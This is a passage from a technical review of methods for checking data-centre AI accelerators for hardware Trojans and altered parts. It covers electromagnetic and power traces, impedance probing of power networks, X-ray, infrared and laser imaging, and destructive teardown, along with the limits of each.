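A Trojan that is always active produces no second kind of behaviour, so detecting it requires a different assumption. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, cut each trace into short windows, calculated the frequencies in each window, and repeated this with longer and longer windows. For each window length, they noted which frequencies stayed stable over repeated runs and counted the bell curves needed to describe the result. They reasoned that a clean circuit goes through different phases of work, so the count should change with window length, whereas an always-on Trojan adds a constant signal that should keep the count steadier. With 500 traces, the count varied considerably for a clean circuit.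 For a circuit with a key-leaking Trojan, it was lower and stayed around three over the middle range of window lengths.

The follow-up, Tahghigh and Salmani's *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026), added a second Trojan, a loop of 101 gates that switches constantly and independently of the encryption. This time the signal from the key-leaking Trojan, based on the same published design as before, needed close to the maximum of ten curves at every window length. The Trojan therefore made the signal look more complex than a clean circuit's in the March paper, after making it look simpler in the January one. In both papers the number of curves changed less with the Trojan than it did for the clean circuit, so the March paper relies on how steady that number is.

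An unusually steady count is a weak basis for an inspection. Neither paper on always-on Trojans reports error rates, and both judge steadiness by plotting the count next to that of a clean circuit. Without a clean circuit, an inspector would not know how steady a count must be to be suspicious. There is also no obvious reason to expect every clean chip to vary as a clean AES circuit does. A clean accelerator running one long matrix multiplication might look very steady.

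### What a probe can measure on a data-centre GPU

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took electrical measurements of a real data-centre accelerator to find out whether an outside observer could tell what a GPU was being used for, not to verify its components. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that senses changes in current, around the auxiliary power cable of an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a plug-in card from the Hopper generation. NVIDIA's GPUs also report their own power use, but the operator controls the software that reads it and could falsify or replay the numbers. The probe belongs to the inspector and does not rely on that software.

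The instrument took 10 million readings a second for five seconds per trace. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 traces of ordinary use, covering 17 open-weight language models, each generating text and going through three forms of training, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle GPU. Their classifier reduced each trace to 30 features, mostly descriptions of its frequencies, and sorted it into training, inference (the ordinary running of a trained model) or other computing. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen. Training was particularly recognisable by a drop in power at the end of each step, which occurs because the GPU spends much of its time waiting for memory while it updates the model's weights.

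The experiment shows that an inspector can collect detailed, repeatable power traces from a current accelerator without opening it, but not that the traces would reveal an altered component. The team used a single H200 and never changed its hardware, so the data cannot show how much two genuine units differ or how much a replaced part would change the traces. The other GPU studies that Gargiulo and Kulp cite, such as attempts to recover a model's structure from magnetic emissions or to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining, are also about software, and none tests whether a data-centre GPU still has its original parts.

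Gargiulo and Kulp chose features that ignore the overall strength of the signal. This makes sense for recognising a program, but it would discard the evidence if an added part made everything draw slightly more power. Their probe also responds only to changes faster than about 34 cycles a second, so it cannot measure steady current such as the constant leakage of a dormant Trojan. An inspector looking for leakage would need a different sensor.

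Most of the information in the traces was at frequencies below about 20 kHz, while an accelerator's clock runs at over 1 GHz. The voltage regulators and their capacitors, which sit between the transistors and the cable, smooth out changes in current as brief as those caused by a Trojan's trigger checking its inputs. A measurement at the cable is more likely to detect changes to the power supply itself. Each regulator switches on and off at its own regular rate, and a replacement from another manufacturer might leave a different ripple in the current. This last point is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

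### Why the workload has to stay fixed

If a five-second trace is enough to tell training from inference, the program has a large effect on the power signal, probably much larger than most altered parts would have. An inspector who compared a trace of this week's training run with one from certification would mostly be measuring the change of program. Even the same program can produce different traces from one run to the next, because a chip's power draw depends on how many bits flip, and hence on the data. Detection methods that don't use a reference sample have the same difficulty. A GPU that alternates between calculating and updating weights behaves in two distinct ways, and a test that looks for a second kind of behaviour could easily mistake this normal alternation for a Trojan.

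The verifier has to supply the program, its input data and any model weights. The test must run with the GPU's clock speed and power setting locked at the values in the reference record, and with no other jobs on the GPU. The verifier also needs to know that the prover ran the test. Attestation can help by confirming the firmware, and the verifier can check that the program's output is correct and arrived on time.

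A single program would exercise only part of the machine. A swapped memory stack is most likely to show up while the GPU is moving data in and out of memory, and a swapped network card while it is sending data to other machines, provided that the probe is on a supply line that feeds the card. An attacker could also design a Trojan to recognise a test that is used every time and stay inactive while it runs. The certifier could record fingerprints for a dozen programs and let the inspector choose among them on the day of the inspection.

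Probes are also harder to place close enough on the newest hardware. An inspector can quickly clamp a probe around the H200 NVL's power cable, but a probe on the supply of Rubin's shared board would record the combined power draw of both GPUs and the Vera processor. A coil near the chip would give a more local signal, as in the FPGA experiments, but the inspector would have to remove the cooling plate to position it, and the GPU would then soon overheat during a demanding test.

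The H200 would be a more practical place to start. Someone could measure the power use and electromagnetic emissions of ten or twenty cards while they run the same few programs. They could then replace a regulator on some of the cards, add a small circuit to others, and repeat the measurements without knowing which cards had been changed or how.

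## Probing the power network with test signals

Power and electromagnetic traces depend on what the chip is computing, and an idle part barely affects them. An inspector can avoid both problems by sending a test signal into the power delivery network and measuring the response, which depends on the parts connected to the network, whether or not they are active.

The inspector is trying to determine impedance, the ratio of voltage to alternating current at a given frequency, so they need to know both voltage and current. Supply-current traces from an H200, such as those in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), are not enough on their own to calculate impedance because they contain no voltage readings.

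The usual instrument for measuring impedance is a vector network analyser. It sends a sine wave down a cable to a contact point on the board, measures the wave that comes back, and repeats this at many other frequencies. A wave in the cable carries voltage and current in a fixed ratio, the cable's characteristic impedance Z₀, which is normally 50 ohms. If the board has a different impedance, the voltage and current cannot keep that ratio, and part of the wave reflects. The reflected wave divided by the incoming one is the reflection coefficient, S₁₁. Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024), in *Parasitic Circus*, give the formula that converts it to impedance:

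Z = Z₀ × (1 + S₁₁) / (1 − S₁₁)

A 50-ohm load reflects nothing, so S₁₁ is 0. A short circuit reflects the whole wave upside down, which makes S₁₁ equal to −1 and Z equal to 0. Power networks are close to a short circuit because their designers want the voltage to stay steady when the current changes. With Z₀ at 50 ohms, an S₁₁ of about −0.992 gives 0.2 ohms, and −0.953 gives 1.2 ohms. The impedance has risen sixfold, but the reflection has shrunk by only 4%. (These examples are for pure resistance. Capacitors and inductors also shift the timing of the wave, so in general S₁₁ and Z are complex numbers.)

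To measure very low impedances, engineers connect two cables to the same point, one to send the signal and the other to pick up the resulting voltage. That voltage is nearly proportional to the impedance.

### Why different frequencies reveal different parts

A processor can change its demand for current much faster than a voltage regulator can respond, so designers place a series of smaller and faster stores of charge between the two. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) reports that the regulator supplies the most charge but responds slowest. Large capacitors come next, then small ones near the chip, and finally the copper planes, which respond fastest but hold the least.

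Each store affects the impedance over its own range of frequencies. A capacitor's impedance falls as the frequency rises, but every real capacitor also has a little inductance, which opposes changes in current and whose impedance rises with frequency. The two effects cancel at the resonance frequency:

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

Here L is the inductance and C the capacitance. With an inductance of 1 nanohenry, a 10-microfarad capacitor resonates at about 1.6 MHz and a 0.1-microfarad capacitor at about 16 MHz. A capacitor contributes less and less above its resonance, so as the frequency rises, the contribution of the large capacitors fades first, then that of the small ones, until mainly the package and the die contribute. Safa and colleagues put the changeover from board to chip at some tens of megahertz.

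The impedance curve also has peaks where the inductance of one stage resonates with the capacitance of another. Zahner and colleagues describe three in a typical processor supply. The lowest-frequency peak comes from the regulator and the large capacitors, the middle one from the board, the socket and the capacitors on the package, and the highest from the package and the die. If only the lowest-frequency peak has moved, an inspector would check the regulators and large capacitors first.

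A change in the curve above 100 MHz can come from a part added to the board as well as from the die, because the board's copper planes form a cavity with its own resonances.

### Tests on ordinary circuit boards

Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, tested 76 circuit boards of seven designs, none of them an AI accelerator. They first chose which of the board's supply voltages to examine and where to place the probe. Points right beside a capacitor work poorly because the capacitor's low impedance dominates the reading. With the board switched off, the network analyser swept from 300 kHz to 3 GHz and took 1,024 readings for each curve. The team designed the probe, which costs about $20 and has two spring-loaded tips with adjustable spacing.

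Software then compares the new curves with those of genuine boards using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. Because it compares the shapes of whole curves, it can reflect a change at any frequency.

| Board | Units | Difference to detect | Contact points |
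|---|---|---|---|
| Custom microprocessor board | 4 | added microcontroller or resistor | 1 |
| Arduino Due | 5 genuine, 5 altered | several added chips | 3 or 5 |
| PYNQ-Z1 | 3 genuine, 2 altered | recycled FPGA | 4 |
| PYNQ-Z2 | 3 genuine, 2 altered | recycled FPGA | 4 |
| MSI desktop motherboard | 4 and 3 from two production lines | one different transistor | 6 |
| Intel network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | imitation board with cheaper parts | 3 |
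| Arduino Uno | 13 official, 26 from two other makers | same layout, different parts | 3 |

The method separated the two groups without error on every design except the PYNQ-Z2, where differences between production batches of the genuine chip caused misclassifications.

The custom board shows most clearly how a particular part affects the impedance. The researchers put a 1-ohm resistor in series with the supply, as an attacker might do to measure the chip's power use. Below 10 MHz, this raised the impedance by 1 ohm, from 0.2 to 1.2 ohms. They expected genuine boards to vary by about 10%, or 0.02 ohms, so they estimated that they could detect any series resistor larger than that. They connected the microcontroller across the supply instead, which produced a dip in the impedance curve at about 30 MHz and further differences above 100 MHz.

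Zhu and colleagues used a legitimate difference between motherboards from two production lines as a stand-in for a counterfeit. They traced the difference in the curves to a single small transistor, then swapped that transistor between boards from the two lines. Each board's curve changed to match the other group's, which is good evidence that the transistor was the cause. These boards have six layers and hundreds of components, so the method can find one small part on a fairly complex board when a contact point is close to it.

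The network cards were real counterfeits bought on the market. The team could identify them from contacts on the card and, less distinctly, through the slot of an unpowered motherboard. An inspector might be able to check a plug-in network module in a similar way without taking it apart.

### Why one contact point is not enough

Capacitors along the supply partly block the test signal, so a measurement at one point mainly describes the parts near it. To cover more of the board, Zhu and colleagues also measure transfer impedance by sending current in at one point and measuring the voltage at another. This detects changes between the two points, but the reading is noisier and becomes less sensitive as the points get farther apart.

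On the Arduino Due, measurements from a single point were between 62.2% and 91.1% accurate, depending on the point. With four points, accuracy was 100% for all five combinations the researchers tried.

Covering a whole board takes time, however. With n contact points there are n(n + 1)/2 impedance curves to measure, or 21 for the six points on the motherboard. A switched-off regulator disconnects its input from its output, so each supply voltage needs its own contact points. The motherboard had more than 30 supplies, and the team measured only one, chosen because its components were spread across the board. Complete coverage of a server tray could easily require hundreds of curves, which would call for an automated probe.

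### Calculating the reference from the design

All the tests in *PDNPulse* rely on boards the researchers assumed to be genuine. A certifier who has the design files but no trusted board could calculate the expected curve instead. Safa and colleagues tried this with a 242-component board of their own. They simulated the reflection from one of its supplies with different numbers of capacitors fitted, then built each version and measured it.

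Some changes were much easier to detect than others. Compared with the simulation for five capacitors, the matching board had a distance score of 21, a board with seven scored 60, and boards with three or fewer scored over 1,300. But removing a capacitor from a neighbouring supply raised the score only from 30 to 33, too small a difference to rely on.

The simulation also needs realistic values for each part's unwanted resistance and inductance, which even the manufacturer may not know precisely. Even with no components fitted, the real board's resonance was 17.2 MHz away from the simulated one because of impurities in the board material. For an accelerator, a simulated curve would probably be most useful for finding large differences before certification. Once certifiers have measured the approved unit, that measurement is a better reference.

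### Changes inside a chip

*PDNPulse* does not cover malicious changes to a chip's internal structure, known as hardware Trojans. Mosavirik, Monfared and colleagues tested for these in *Silicon Echoes* (2023), using a 28-nanometre programmable chip. They sent test signals into the chip's power supply in three frequency bands, because the best band depends on how much of the die a change affects. They detected inactive Trojans that were 1.8% to 2.9% the size of their host circuits.

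This method can reveal an inactive Trojan because the Trojan's transistors and wires add capacitance even when they never switch. This is an advantage over power traces. The percentages are relative to the host circuit, not the whole chip, so they are of little use for estimating how large a Trojan in a GPU would have to be for the method to detect it.

The test conditions were also favourable. The chip was idle, and the researchers had direct access to its power rail. The rail had no decoupling capacitors, which keep a chip's voltage steady. On a normal board, those capacitors give the test signal another path to ground before it reaches the die.

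Reflections can also reveal wear. Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023), in *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, artificially aged several microcontrollers to imitate recycled chips sold as new, and detected them with a portable network analyser. This sensitivity could help accelerator inspectors detect used replacement chips, but it could also cause false alarms as certified chips age.

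### Putting the sensor on the chip

A chip can also measure its own power supply. In *ImpedanceVerif*, Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023) programmed a simple network analyser into a 28-nanometre FPGA on a small development board. One part of the circuit repeatedly switches a known current on and off at a chosen frequency, which makes the supply voltage dip. Another part, a ring oscillator, is a loop of logic gates that runs more slowly when the voltage falls, so its speed indicates the size of the dip. Dividing the change in voltage by the change in current gives the approximate impedance. A sweep of 152 frequencies from 100 Hz to 588 MHz takes seconds.

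The researchers measured each board, altered it, and measured it again:

| Change | Largest shift in average impedance (milliohms) | Frequency of that shift |
|---|---|---|
| None, same board on another day | 1.67 | 316 MHz |
| 10-milliohm resistor added | 52.08 | 588 MHz |
| Three 470-nanofarad capacitors removed | 3.83 | 1.57 kHz |
| Eight 47-nanofarad capacitors removed | 5.95 | 39.9 MHz |
| Electromagnetic probe held close to the chip | 13.65 | 285 MHz |
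| Part of the chip's package polished away | 18.49 | 431 MHz |

The probe's metal tip altered the resonance without touching the chip, by disturbing the electric and magnetic fields around it. Polishing removed some of the plastic, which contributes to the capacitance of the wiring beneath it. Both effects appeared at hundreds of megahertz, where the package and die dominate.

The result for the larger capacitors is harder to explain. Three 470-nanofarad capacitors together have an impedance of about 72 ohms at 1.57 kHz, so removing them should make almost no difference to a supply whose impedance is a small fraction of an ohm. The shift was only 2.3 times as large as the shift on the untouched board, and it may have come from drift or from the soldering. The results for the resistor, the probe and the polished package are stronger evidence.

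Mosavirik and colleagues compared each board with its own earlier curve, so their experiment resembles an inspection that uses an earlier record of each unit. But they tested most of the alterations on a single board, which is too few to estimate the rates of false alarms and missed alterations.

A sensor inside the chip on the supply for the processor's core does not register changes on the separate supply for the input and output pins. When the researchers connected three wires to an input/output port, they needed a second sensor on that supply to detect the wires. The sensors work only while the chip has power, so they can detect an attack made while the machine is switched off only if the attack leaves a lasting change.

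Engineers can program this kind of sensor into an FPGA, but a GPU's circuits are fixed at manufacture, so NVIDIA would have to build a sensor into a future design or add a separate measuring chip to the board. A verifier would also need proof that the readings came from that sensor. The GPU could sign them with its attestation key, but *ImpedanceVerif* assumes that the attacker has not altered the sensor itself.

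### Exposing the back of the die

High-power processors usually sit upside down in their packages, with the transistors facing the board and the back of the silicon facing the heat sink. This helps with cooling, but an attacker who removes the heat sink and lid can examine the circuits through the bare silicon with infrared light. A 2024 study used impedance sensing on a 16-nanometre chip and detected both the removal of the heat sink and the exposure of the chip's back.

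That would be a useful alarm on Rubin, but technicians also remove cooling plates for repairs, so a detected removal would not prove an attack. Other kinds of sensor might detect later stages of an attack. *Goos-Hanchen-Shift Photonic Sensor for Nanometer-Scale Delayering and Tamper Detection in Semiconductor Packages* (2026) proposes an optical sensor to detect the removal of thin layers from a package.

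### One die checking its neighbours

Of the published experiments, *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) probably used the hardware most like an accelerator. Its AMD FPGA has three programmable dies and high-bandwidth memory in one package, mounted on an interposer, a layer of silicon whose wires connect the dies. A large GPU has a broadly similar structure but draws far more power. The FPGA's three dies have separate power connections but share a wider supply network, so a disturbance from one die reaches the others.

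The researchers spread 32 measuring blocks over the first die. Each block contained a circuit that draws current at a chosen frequency and a sensor that detects small voltage changes by measuring how much they delay a signal. The researchers then reprogrammed the other dies and compared the readings using a statistical test that measures the gap between two averages relative to the scatter in the data. A score above 4.5 or below -4.5 counted as a difference.

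An encryption circuit with a Trojan on the second die gave scores well beyond the limit of 4.5, while repeated measurements of the clean circuit stayed within it. The method can detect the Trojan even when it is inactive. It also distinguished a design that used 129 of the interposer's connections from one that used 133. On the third, more distant die, it distinguished two versions of the same circuit with different wiring.

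The verifier can also use the measuring blocks to challenge the prover by picking a random set of blocks and frequencies. Each combination produces its own impedance profile, so a prover who replayed old readings would probably give the wrong answer. However, the certifier has to record a reference profile for every combination that an inspector might later use.

Monfared and colleagues made all the changes in these tests by reprogramming. They did not cut a wire in the interposer, attach a probe to it, replace a die or change the memory. The clean and altered circuits ran on the same silicon, which removed manufacturing variation from the comparison. An obvious next question, and an important one for accelerators, is whether one die could be used to detect that a neighbouring HBM stack had been swapped.

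### The step to a data-centre accelerator

None of these experiments used a data-centre accelerator, whose main supply is a much harder target than a small board's. Designers set the supply's highest acceptable impedance by dividing the voltage drop they can allow by the largest sudden rise in current. Signal Integrity Journal's *The Challenge of Measuring a 40 µΩ, 2000 Amp PDN* (2023) calculates a limit of 40 micro-ohms for a 0.8-volt supply that may vary by 80 millivolts when the current jumps by 2,000 amperes. That is one five-thousandth of the 0.2 ohms on the custom board in *PDNPulse*. The figure is realistic for AI hardware, since I-Connect007's *Micro-ohm Power Delivery Network for AI-driven GPUs* puts the requirement for NVIDIA's H100 and H200 in the micro-ohm range, and Zahner and colleagues report projections of 2,000 amperes or more per processor by 2028.

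Such a low impedance makes added chips difficult to detect. Zhu and colleagues modelled their microcontroller as a small circuit whose impedance falls to 3 ohms at resonance. Connecting 3 ohms across a 0.2-ohm supply lowers the total impedance by about 6%, but across a 40-micro-ohm supply the reduction is only about 0.001%. The real difference might be less extreme, because an accelerator's impedance may be well above 40 micro-ohms at the frequency where the microcontroller resonates. Still, the team's own simulations support the same conclusion, because detection became less accurate when they doubled the number of capacitors.

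A part in series with the main supply has the opposite effect. The 1-ohm resistor from *PDNPulse* could not be used there, since even 1 milliohm would drop a full volt at 1,000 amperes and the processor would stop working. A resistance of 10 micro-ohms would raise a 40-micro-ohm impedance by a quarter. In principle, series changes should be easy to detect, provided that the inspector can measure micro-ohms reliably.

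That measurement is possible, but the resistance of the test equipment can easily distort it. According to Signal Integrity Journal, the shield of a one-metre test cable has a resistance of about 15 milliohms and a probe pin has about the same, each several hundred times the impedance the inspector wants to measure. Calibration often fails to remove these resistances because bending the cable or pressing harder on the pin changes them by about as much as the supply's impedance. Engineers instead add an isolator to suppress the error. For a 40-micro-ohm supply, the isolator has to reduce the error about 7,500-fold. In a simulation with an isolator that reduced it about 700-fold, the reading was wrong by almost 100%.

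A running accelerator adds electrical noise. Another article in Signal Integrity Journal describes how power-supply noise limits such measurements on a 1,500-ampere demonstration board. Switching the machine off, as in *PDNPulse*, would remove the noise, but the transistors' capacitance depends on voltage, so the reference curve would also have to come from an unpowered unit.

Changes inside the GPU die are even harder to detect from the board. According to Design007 Magazine, the H100 has substantial capacitance on the die, and the board's designers have to add more. An accelerator can't have a bare power rail like the one in *Silicon Echoes* because it could not run at full load without its capacitors. A small Trojan or a cut wire would change the total capacitance by a tiny fraction, which an external probe is unlikely to detect. Sensors spread across the die have a better chance because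 they are closer to the circuits.

External probing looks much more promising for the accelerator's smaller supplies. The network module, management controller and sensors do not need thousands of amperes, so their supplies should be closer to those of a desktop motherboard. Many of the simpler alterations, such as an extra chip on a network module or a missing enclosure sensor, would also show up on these supplies. A test on a few server trays could show fairly cheaply whether the *PDNPulse* results carry over.

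Access to the power network for probing is likely to get worse as power delivery changes. In most systems today the regulators sit beside the processor, but Zahner and colleagues expect a move to regulators mounted directly below it, with some capacitors embedded in the package or board. In their simulations, moving a regulator from 50 millimetres away to a position under the die cut the inductance of the current path by nearly half, so a reference curve from the older layout would be useless for the newer one. Some designs also put a final regulator in the processor's package or on the die. Because a regulator isolates its output from its input, a probe on the board would reveal little about the circuits that this final regulator supplies.

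Zhu and colleagues suggest that manufacturers design boards with contact points for impedance tests. On Rubin, those points would have to lead to a connector at the board's edge, clear of the cooling plate. The extra wiring would add inductance and limit the test to lower frequencies, which are suitable for checking regulators and capacitors but not the die.

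## X-rays, microscopy and destructive teardown

Inspectors can use power traces and impedance curves to detect that something has changed, but often not to identify what. Both methods also depend on a reference sample that is assumed to be genuine. Imaging helps with both problems because it shows the parts themselves, but the time and damage involved rise steeply with the level of detail, from photographing a board, which takes seconds and does no harm, to imaging every logic gate on a chip, which takes days and destroys the chip.

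### Looking at the board

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes ways to catch a data centre owner who secretly moves data past a verifier's monitors. It suggests that inspectors could check most machines superficially from the outside. Opening a server puts it out of use for a while, but can reveal hidden devices such as an undeclared hard drive.

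The inspector would take off the accelerator's cooling plate, photograph both sides of the board and compare the pictures with those in the reference record. This should reveal an extra chip or a missing sensor, and the accelerator still works afterwards if someone refits the plate properly. A rack has so many components that software would have to do most of the comparing.

A photograph shows only the outside of each package, which can be misleading. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes an earlier survey of memory cards all labeled with the same brand and capacity. Huang dissolved the plastic with acid and found that the chips inside varied greatly.

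### X-raying boards and packages

An X-ray can show the inside of a package without opening it. Metal parts such as solder joints and wires stand out, but silicon is nearly transparent to ordinary X-rays. According to Huang, an image can therefore show the size of a die and the position of its connecting wires, but very little about its transistors. That would probably be enough to count an accelerator's memory stacks or find a chip hidden beneath another part, but it would not reveal a Trojan inside the GPU die. Copper absorbs X-rays strongly, so the inspector would probably still have to remove the cooling plate.

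The electronics industry already uses X-rays to find counterfeit parts. SAE International's standard AS6171/5, *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods* (2022), sets out how to do this with film, digital and real-time X-ray images, and with computed tomography (CT), which combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. The inspector compares the internal construction of the package and die with that of a sample part. X-rays can also reveal damage from careless removal, such as overheating during desoldering, and so might expose a used part sold as new.

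If no sample part is available, inspectors following the standard compare parts from the same uniform group with one another, using whatever technical data they have. MIRI reports that the SL5 Standard, a set of security requirements for AI, also calls for X-ray examination of components.

### Seeing through silicon with infrared light

Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Huang removed the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera, lit chips with infrared LEDs and photographed their lowest layer of wiring through the back of the silicon. The chips were already soldered to boards, and the process did not damage them. The method works only if the back of the silicon is exposed, so an accelerator's cooling plate and lid would both have to come off.

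The tests used a touchscreen controller from older iPhones and a processor made on a 55-nanometre process. (Manufacturing generations are named in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) In the sharpest image, each pixel covered 1.13 micrometres, about the limit for this kind of light. Blocks of memory were easy to recognise, but individual logic gates were not. If Rubin's 336 billion transistors were spread evenly over two compute dies of about 850 square millimetres each, one pixel would cover around 250 of them.

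Huang therefore proposes combining the camera with a self-test built into the chip. The self-test checks the individual gates, which the camera cannot resolve. A Trojan could fake the right answers, but it would need extra circuitry. If the designer makes the test complicated enough, that circuitry should be large enough for the camera to detect. Huang supports this with a rough calculation for a 28-nanometre chip, but does not test the method on an actual Trojan.

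### Reading logic states with a laser

Laser logic-state imaging gives more detail by showing which transistors are on. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, used it to look for dormant Trojans. They stopped the chip's clock and varied its supply voltage slightly, about 80,000 times a second, while a laser scanned the back of the silicon. The changing voltage alters how much light each transistor reflects, and the effect depends on whether the transistor is on or off. Subtracting the resulting map from an earlier one shows what has changed, provided the clock stopped at the same point in the program both times.

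The researchers tested two 28-nanometre FPGAs and one 20-nanometre FPGA. They could detect a rerouted signal, a single changed configuration bit, and two published Trojans, one of which added only six gates. Two maps of the same clean design showed no clear differences.

Krachenfels and colleagues call the method non-invasive because they did not cut or thin the silicon, but they had to alter the boards considerably. They removed every capacitor of 0.1 microfarads or more from the supply because these would have smoothed out the voltage changes. On two boards they also replaced the voltage regulator. One chip had a lid, which they prised off with a knife after cooling the chip in a household freezer. The chip survives, but the capacitors must be refitted before it can return to normal service. The researchers suggest designing boards with switches that disconnect the capacitors for inspection.

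The microscope costs roughly a million dollars, according to Huang, and it is slow. Several of the scans spent 3.3 milliseconds on each point. At that speed, with one point per micrometre, scanning a single Rubin compute die would take about a month. The laser spot is about a micrometre wide. A special lens can narrow it to 250 nanometres, and Intel has used the technique on a 14-nanometre test chip, but Rubin's transistors are even smaller.

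The technique might also miss some tampering with a GPU. The researchers changed their FPGA by reprogramming it, which switches transistors on or off. An attacker who cut a GPU's wiring might leave every transistor in its usual state, and the laser map would then look normal. The GPU's manufacturer might also refuse to allow the test because it might expose the secret keys that attestation depends on. Members of the same team had earlier used the technique to extract a secret key from a microcontroller's memory.

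### Removing material and using an electron microscope

A scanning electron microscope can resolve details of a few nanometres, but only on the surface. To see the transistors, the inspector has to remove the material covering them, which destroys the chip.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on four chips, none of them an AI accelerator. Moos had designed the chips during doctoral research, so the researchers had both the design files and the finished chips. The red team created alterations for the blue team to find.

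According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the red team altered the design files because nobody could insert a Trojan into a finished chip. It changed standard cells, the small ready-made blocks from which designers assemble a chip's logic. In each file, the red team changed four logic cells to filler, which occupies empty space, so the real chip appeared to have four extra logic cells. It also changed the type of six other cells, so those appeared replaced.

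The blue team milled down the back of each chip, dissolved the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed layer of cells. The picture of the 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 microscope images, according to *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* from HGI, the university's IT security institute.

Software stitched the images together and aligned them with the design file, correcting for slight distortion in the stitched picture. It then cut out the image of each cell and checked it against the file. If the file showed filler, the software searched for vias, the small vertical metal connections that logic cells contain. If the file showed a logic cell, it compared the image with a reference picture of that type of cell, and in some cases also compared the pattern of vias.

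| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

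The blue team found 37 of the 40 alterations and missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. That rate is low, but every chip had at least six false alarms, so a flagged cell is only a reason to look more closely. Dirt caused 161 of the false alarms, and on the smallest chip a speck of dust or a hair could cover a whole row of cells. Ruhr University Bochum says that a clean room and a microscope made for imaging chips would improve the results.

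Better software helps too. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analysed the same images with a new method and found all six replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, with fewer false alarms than before. On the 65-nanometre chip, however, the method produced more than 5,000 false alarms. They also found that all four chips, especially the 28-nanometre one, had cells with different functions that look almost identical in these images. An image that matches the design file therefore cannot completely rule out an alteration, even with an excellent microscope.

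The pictures in both studies show only the layer of cells. If someone had cut a wire higher up, as in the earlier example of a disconnected usage meter, the inspector would have to remove and photograph the wiring layers one by one to find the cut.

### Leading-edge chips and stacked memory

A current GPU is far larger than the Bochum chips. At the speed the team achieved on its 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would take about seven years to photograph both of Rubin's compute dies. A hundred microscopes could do it in a month, but Rubin's smaller features would need sharper images, which take longer to capture. At the 28-nanometre chip's false-alarm rate, a GPU with ten billion standard cells would also produce about 2.5 million false alarms for people to check.

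The sharpest X-ray images of a recent chip come from ptychography. A machine moves the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny overlapping steps and records how the sample scatters the X-rays at each step. Software then reconstructs a three-dimensional picture. EPFL's *X-ray world record* reports that researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used ptychography in 2024 to image part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, which is fine enough to show transistors and the wiring above them.

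Although X-ray imaging is itself non-destructive, the researchers destroyed the chip by first cutting out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgraded X-ray source could in theory reduce to one, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). At one hour per sample, imaging a whole Rubin compute die in pieces of that size would take about 5,000 years. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who are members of the same group, still described the throughput as too low for large-scale chip inspection. They are working on faster scans that use the regular, layered structure of chips.

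For now, ptychography is more useful for examining a few chosen spots, such as the output of a usage meter. It also requires a synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a building. Few exist, and Huang warns that someone could swap or alter a chip on its way to one.

Stacked memory is harder to examine than a single die. Infrared light and lasers can reach the circuits of the outermost die, but that die's metal wiring hides the dies beneath it. Using an electron microscope would require taking the stack apart and preparing each die separately. CT could probably show how many dies a stack contains and whether their connections line up, but not the transistors. None of the imaging experiments described here used high-bandwidth memory or a complete accelerator package.

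### Establishing that a reference sample is genuine

Imaging every accelerator is impractical, but imaging a few could make the cheaper methods more reliable. In the fingerprinting method of Agrawal and colleagues, the tester already takes the reference chips apart after recording their power use. A certifier could do the same with a few accelerators picked at random from a production run, also recording their impedance curves before taking them apart. The certifier would need to destroy more accelerators to catch rarer alterations.

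The manufacturer must not know in advance which units will go to the laboratory, or it could supply clean ones. The certifier also has to guard the samples until the analysis is over.

Dissecting a sample leaves the accelerators that stay in service unexamined inside. If only one in a thousand contains a Trojan, the dissected units will probably all be clean, and the altered one must be found by electrical comparison. Imaging improves the reference sample for that comparison, but it doesn't make a small Trojan any easier to detect from outside.

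A certifier could save money by dissecting only the parts that matter most. MIRI notes that some of the most likely hiding places are also cheap to replace, such as network cards, which cost much less than GPUs. MIRI is unsure whether teardown favours the inspector or the attacker, but it expects teardown to deter cheating. An agency that takes hardware away has almost unlimited time to study it, and the owner cannot know what the agency will miss.

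### Design files and open designs

A certifier without design files can still compare images of two accelerators, but to find a Trojan in the foundry's masks, it needs the files from before the design went to the foundry. Those files help only if the designer is honest, and Puschner and colleagues assume that the original design is clean.

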